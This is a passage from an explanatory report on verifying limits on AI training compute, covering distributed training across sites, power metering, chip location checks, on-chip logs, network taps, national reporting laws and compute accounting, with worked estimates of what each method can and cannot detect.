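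In Epoch AI's design, each site would hold a copy of the model and take about 5 seconds to process its share of each batch of text. The sites would then combine their proposed corrections to the weights so that all the copies stayed identical. With 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, they would send about 1.1 petabits (1.1 × 10^15 bits) around the ring of sites after every batch. The links would carry 6 petabits a second, so the exchange would take about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel.

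That is less than 5% of the time spent on each batch. Even if the chips did nothing useful while they waited, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

This kind of distribution would hardly help an operator avoid detection. An average site would draw about 435 MW, and the plants that Epoch AI selected have 307 to 779 MW to spare. Even the smallest site would draw about 30 times the 10 MW at which hidden data centers become hard to find. Workers would also have to lay thousands of kilometers of cable.

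The sites' power draw might reveal that they were working together. They would all finish a batch at about the same time, so their power should rise and fall together every 5 seconds. A verifier with fast meters at several declared sites could compare the readings to look for this pattern. Nobody appears to have tested this, and batteries at the sites could weaken the signal.

Companies have already used or tested less extreme versions of the design. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't get enough power in one place. Its design could in principle extend to more than 1,000 sites, but Epoch AI sees little advantage in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them".

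### Many small sites

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for sites to exchange corrections after every batch. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports training an 800-million-parameter model with long texts split among machines. Over a 300-megabit-per-second link, uncompressed training ran more than 20 times slower than over a data-center network and was estimated to take more than 150 days. Compressing the data recovered much of the speed without reducing the model's quality.

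Developers can also have the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. Lidin and colleagues used this approach for Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet when they described it in March 2026. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, and started again, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

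The training used 1.1 trillion tokens and about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. The model did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it is much easier than matching a model built with the best methods of 2026.

Larger organizations are also working on distributed training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which loosely linked clusters train at their own pace, with results comparable to standard training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

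| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Reported cost of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | Chips waited about 18% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Clusters in four US regions | Quality comparable to standard training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 groups, usually of eight B200s | Chips waited about 5.5% of the time |

Distributed training also requires more computation, because the copies of the model at separate sites drift apart and each operation contributes less to the final result. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training across eight sites instead of one took 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same performance. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and no one has trained a model across that many sites to check it.

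Training runs over the internet are also still small. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that their developers will gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Training runs distributed over the internet can matter for an agreement with a low limit without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest internet run kept growing 20-fold a year, it would pass that limit about three months after Covenant-72B, but would take almost two years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

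Covenant-72B's training run used very little power. At about 2.7 kW per chip including cooling, each group of eight B200s draws 22 kW, and all 20 groups together draw about 435 kW. An average site in the 23-site design would draw a thousand times as much as the whole run.

### Why adding up the power is not enough

If a verifier knows every site, it can add their meter readings together and treat the total much like the reading from one large data center. A thousand declared sites drawing 40 kW each would total 40 MW. The total wouldn't show that the sites were training one model, so the verifier would also need network records or the operators' declarations.

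Undeclared sites have no meter readings to add up, and a national electricity total would combine their power with everyone else's. A distributed 40 MW run would use 0.35 terawatt-hours if it ran for a year, about a ninetieth of the uncertainty in Guidi and colleagues' estimate for large American data centers. Even if distribution made the run need six times as much computation, the extra energy would be well within that uncertainty.

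Distributing a run therefore weakens methods that look for large sites, such as power readings and satellite images. Methods that count chips are less affected, and the inefficiency of scattered training helps them because it requires more chips. If a 29,000-chip run needed six times as much computation when spread over 10,000 sites, it would take about 174,000 H100s to finish in the same time. An operator would find it much harder to keep that many chips out of a good inventory.

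*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that frontier-scale training may no longer require large data centers, and argues that regulators must design rules to detect scattered runs. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a researcher simulated such runs by extrapolating from published experiments to larger scales. MIRI then tightened the draft treaty's rules on which groups of chips operators must register. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a violator to use five times as many sites.

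MIRI expects chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to expose a violation of this kind, and doesn't mention power readings in its summary. A secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit each one, and any technician could report it. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network would stay secret, but its estimates come from a simulation, not a trial against people trying to hide one. Inspectors limited to 20 challenge inspections a year could visit only a tiny fraction of the sites. They would need a tip or a missing shipment of chips to know where to start, and records at the first site to find the others.

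## Chip-based mechanisms and compute reporting

Once the chips at a declared site are on record, a verifier can use more than power readings. A chip can prove its identity, show roughly where it is, and keep a signed record of the programs it runs. Its messages to and from other chips can also pass through a device that copies them. Current laws on training computation use none of these methods and rely mostly on developers' own reports.

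### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the version under discussion in the United States, which times a signal between the chip and several reference servers around the world. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds within a 5-millisecond round trip is at most 500 km from the server. A chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away.

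An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't pass for a nearby one. The chip has to sign the reply with a secret key stored inside it, or any computer in the right place could answer instead. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, so the method is much better at confirming which country a chip is in than which building.

A power meter can't show which chips are drawing the power. If an operator moved 1,000 registered chips to a hidden site and replaced them with other equipment that drew the same power, the meter reading wouldn't change. A location check would show that the chips had moved or stopped responding. This helps a little with undeclared sites because a verifier can ask what happened to unresponsive chips, although some will only have failed or been switched off.

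Smuggling could divert enough chips for a large training run. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. At $30,000 a chip, one billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, more than the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run at 10^26 FLOP.

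Nvidia already has a product that does part of this job. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an early version, which estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The finished service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. According to Nvidia, a program on the operator's machine reads each chip's condition, including power draw and temperature, and sends the readings to Nvidia. On newer chips, it also collects signed measurements of the chip's configuration, which an Nvidia service compares with the expected values. This comparison confirms that the chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, but it doesn't show what work the chip did.

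On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites, and that the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will check chips' locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and it has announced no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

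Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but the signed configuration check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia was exploring ways to bring location checks to older chips when TRT World reported on the early version.

A US law on chip location may follow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* summarizes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips. But the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms, including periodic audits at the customer's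 site. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an operator who expected an audit could move chips beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, though Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable. On 3 December Congress was still considering the bill, possibly as part of the annual defense act, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia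 scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Trust is a bigger obstacle to using these checks in an international agreement. The US government can rely on an American chipmaker to report on foreign customers, but China has less reason to trust those reports. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that they could. The United States would presumably have similar doubts about location reports from a Chinese chipmaker.

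### Secure boot and signed logs

A chip with secure boot checks the signature on its basic software each time it starts and runs only versions that the holder of the signing key has approved. A related feature, confidential computing, runs programs in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip can then sign a statement of what it loaded.

A verifier could use both features to get a log of the chip's work that the operator can't rewrite. The log might record which program ran and for how long, along with a fingerprint of the model's weights taken at regular intervals. The verifier could then confirm that the chips carried out only the licensed run, which a power reading can't establish. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method they consider.

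Such a chip could also count operations directly, which would avoid the uncertain conversion from energy to FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks would be hard to disable all at once, but no single enclosure protects them.

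Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in or out. This design is easier to protect physically, but a single successful attack on the guarantee processor would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest design reuses the chip's existing performance counters and has the weaknesses already described. The paper suggests the counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for cases where the stakes are higher.

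Many chips already have some form of secure boot or confidential computing, because customers want protection from hackers. Adapting those features for verification is much harder, since the verifier has to worry about the operator and the manufacturer as well. A manufacturer could build in a secret way to sign false logs. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems:

- confirming from a scan of a finished chip that it matches its published design;
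- developing open security designs that outsiders have examined thoroughly, and getting chipmakers to adopt them;
- working out from trustworthy logs what a program really did, even if its author tried to obscure it.

Chips without adequate security might have to be replaced, which could take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the on-chip methods most useful for a treaty are also among the least developed. A system that can disable a chip also gives its controller considerable power. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve disabling a chip.

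### Recording traffic between chips

A network tap copies the data passing between chips. Chips working on one large training run must exchange results constantly, so a tap can record a lot of traffic. The verifier can compare this traffic with what the declared program should have produced, preferably inside a secure machine that reveals only the outcome of the comparison.

A tap on the links between chips can provide direct evidence of what the chips were doing, while inspectors using a power meter can only infer this from how hard the chips worked. Even if two runs drew identical power, the messages between their chips would contain different numbers. An operator could encrypt those messages, so an agreement would have to place the tap on unencrypted links or provide the decryption keys.

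One full set of corrections for the 500-billion-parameter model considered earlier is about a terabyte, at 16 bits per correction. A tap couldn't keep all the traffic from a 100-day run, so it would have to store samples or short fingerprints. It would also handle weights, training data and possibly user messages, which makes it more intrusive than a meter. Both sides would need to examine the device and guard it.

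Network taps can be installed on existing clusters, which makes them attractive for chips with poor built-in security. But according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip. Suitable devices may still have to be developed, and a method is still needed to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

A tap on the cables between servers would also miss work that stays inside one server. Eight H100s in one server, running at 40% utilization, could do about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days, which is enough to fine-tune a fairly large model. A power meter could still show that the chips were busy.

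### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these ideas with methods that rely on people. Their RAND working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of its work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure older chips |
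| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether re-executed, declared work accounts for all use | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
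| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence | Hard for other parties to check |

The researchers describe the six layers as largely independent. An operator can probably still circumvent the three technical layers. States could start with the three human ones, but the report rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear. A treaty signed in late 2026 would therefore depend heavily on people and inspections while engineers finished the devices.

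*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight other proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven a register of chip locations, but only four include off-chip verification and only three include rerunning declared work. The paper considers a combination of cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip checks and reruns technically sufficient at declared sites. This judgment depends partly on the verifier being able to demand that the chips be turned off if doubts remain. A government may not accept that condition for a site its economy relies on.

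### What the reporting laws require

Governments have so far chosen a much simpler approach, in which developers calculate how much computation they used and follow the rules for that amount.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | In force for these models since August 2025 |
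| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
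| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations for most models; separate threshold for computing clusters | Report large training runs, safety tests and large clusters to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

SB 53 counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, which partly corrects the undercount in rules that include only the original training run. But it uses the total mainly to decide which companies it covers, and it creates no system for measuring computation independently. The European Commission has more power to question a developer's figure because it can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, but it has no meter on the training cluster.

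Self-reporting costs little and works well for companies that intend to comply. A developer knows its model's size and how much text it used, so it can calculate training computation much more accurately than an outsider can from a power reading. False reports also carry legal and commercial risks, especially if employees know the real number. But self-reporting offers little protection against a government that has ordered its developers to lie.

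Cloud companies can provide a partial check because they already record how many chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A regulator could ask them to report customers whose total chip-hours approached a threshold, and this would not require access to any code. But a customer could divide its work among several providers, and no cloud company keeps these records for developers that own their data centers, as some of the largest do.

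Power readings could help regulators check compute reports even if they are too imprecise for a treaty. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, for a run that really used 1.5 × 10^25. On H100s at 40% utilization and 1.2 kW per chip, the reported run should have taken 7.5 gigawatt-hours, but a meter on the cluster would show 12.5, which would give the regulator good reason to ask questions. The developer might then claim that its chips reached only 24% utilization, which would explain the extra energy. Utilization that low is possible, so the regulator would need to rerun part of the job to check the claim.

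The revoked order's rule on clusters would have been easier to check with electricity data. It covered clusters with very fast internal networking and a peak rate above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that rate in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 120 MW at full load. Whatever a company reports, it can't run a cluster of that size on a 20 MW grid connection.

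### Compute accounting

Compute accounting tests an operator's declaration by rerunning a sample of the work and comparing the expected energy use with the meter reading.

Suppose a site declares 1,000 H100s and the verifier reviews 1,000 hours of operation, a little under six weeks. The verifier must then account for one million chip-hours. The energy figures below are assumed for this example and include cooling.

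| Declared use | Chip-hours | Energy per chip-hour | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 600,000 | 1.2 kWh | 720 MWh |
| Inference | 300,000 | 0.9 kWh | 270 MWh |
| Idle | 100,000 | 0.3 kWh | 30 MWh |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,020 MWh |

At 40% utilization, the declared training comes to about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. If the verifier can also predict the site's energy use to within 3%, or 31 MWh, a reading between 989 and 1,051 MWh would be consistent with the declaration.

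| What really happened | Does the meter show it? | Does re-execution show it? |
|---|---|---|
| All the "idle" chips were training | Yes, the total is 90 MWh too high | No |
| The "idle" chips trained for 30,000 of their 100,000 chip-hours | No, 27 MWh is within the margin | No |
| The declared inference never ran, and training used the same energy | No | Yes, if the sample includes the false work |
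| The declared training took only 540,000 chip-hours, and a second model used the other 60,000 | No | Only if the verifier knows how fast the job should run |
| One long run appears in the declaration as two unrelated ones | No | Yes, if the verifier checks the starting weights |
| Another 200 chips trained on the metered supply | Yes, the total is 240 MWh too high | No |
| Another 200 chips trained on an unmetered supply | No | No |
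| The operator lied about what the model is for | No | Usually not |

Meters and re-execution detect different lies, but each leaves a gap, and an operator can exploit several gaps at once. The 30,000 hidden chip-hours in the second row amount to 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the 60,000 in the fourth row to 8.6 × 10^22. Together they total 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 15% of the declared training and more than the draft treaty allows for further training of an existing model. At a site with 100 times as many chips, the hidden training would total 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the same percentages.

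The gap in the fourth row is the larger of the two, and a better power meter wouldn't close it, because the chips were as busy as the operator said and the energy total is correct. The verifier has to recognize that the declared job should have finished 10% sooner. That requires predicting the best achievable utilization and power draw of a given workload, which Baker and colleagues list as a research problem. An operator can always blame a slow network or a badly written program, and sometimes that explanation will be true.

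A 3% margin is also optimistic, because chips of the same model differed by about that much in the A100 tests, even before accounting for uncertainty about cooling or clock speed.

Re-execution itself needs relatively little computing power. If the verifier divides the declared work into 1,000 equal segments and 5% are false, rerunning 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. At 900 chip-hours per segment, this would require a trusted cluster of 54 chips for the same 1,000 hours. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed, but the cluster must still be large enough to hold the model. If only 1% of the segments were false, the verifier would have to rerun about 300 for the same chance.

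The reruns won't match the originals exactly, because chips can round numbers differently when they perform the same operations in a different order. The verifier has to accept small differences, which an operator may be able to exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheater could design data or code to pass a partial rerun. Both sides have to trust the chips in the verifier's cluster too, which may be difficult if one side's companies made them all.

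### The methods compared

No method can establish all four facts: whether undeclared sites exist, how much computation took place, what kind of work it was, and which run it belonged to. The entries for signed logs and network taps describe what these methods could do if the research succeeds.

| Method | Undeclared sites | Amount of computation | Training or permitted work | Whether it was the declared run | Cooperation needed | Readiness in late 2026 | Main failure |
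|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy at the facility | Weak screen from about 10 MW | Loose upper limit | No | No | Utility or operator | Usable now | The same energy fits many kinds of work |
| Fast facility meter | No | No | Yes, in simulation | No | Site access | Untested at a working facility | Equipment that smooths power draw |
| Power sensors with re-execution | No | Tighter upper limit | Yes | Yes | Operator's programs and data; trusted cluster | Parts tested on single chips | Spare time in the declared schedule; unmetered power |
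| Location checks | Indirectly, through missing chips | No | No | No | Chipmaker and operator | Available for the newest Nvidia chips | Distrust of the chipmaker; older chips |
| Signed workload logs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chipmaker and operator | Needs research | A hidden flaw or stolen key |
| Network taps | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, with re-execution | Access to the cluster's links | Needs research | Work that stays inside one server |
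| Developer reports | No | If honest | If honest | If honest | Developer | Already in law | False or missing reports |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Varies | Usable now | Few or loyal staff |

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons, as in the search for undeclared sites. Power meters and signed logs work well together because forging a log doesn't change how much electricity the chips use, and running a cable around the meter doesn't change what the chips record. Location checks add less to signed logs because both depend on keys that the chipmaker installed. Someone who obtained those keys could falsify both a chip's location and the record of its work. They could also falsify on-chip power readings if the chip signed them with the same keys.

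Off-chip sensors and network taps use different technologies but are installed at the same site. An operator who controls the site might evade both with one hidden room that has its own power and network cables, so searching for hidden rooms would strengthen both methods. Developer reports and compute accounting both start from the operator's list. Re-execution can expose false entries on that list, and a power meter can reveal that work is missing from it, but only if that work used metered power.

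Devices that the verifier has installed elsewhere cannot monitor an undeclared site. Location checks may show that chips are missing, and a technician may reveal where they went. These two sources are fairly independent, since one depends on the chipmaker's keys and the other on a person's willingness to talk. Neither will help much if the chips are too old to report their location and the few people who know about the site stay silent.
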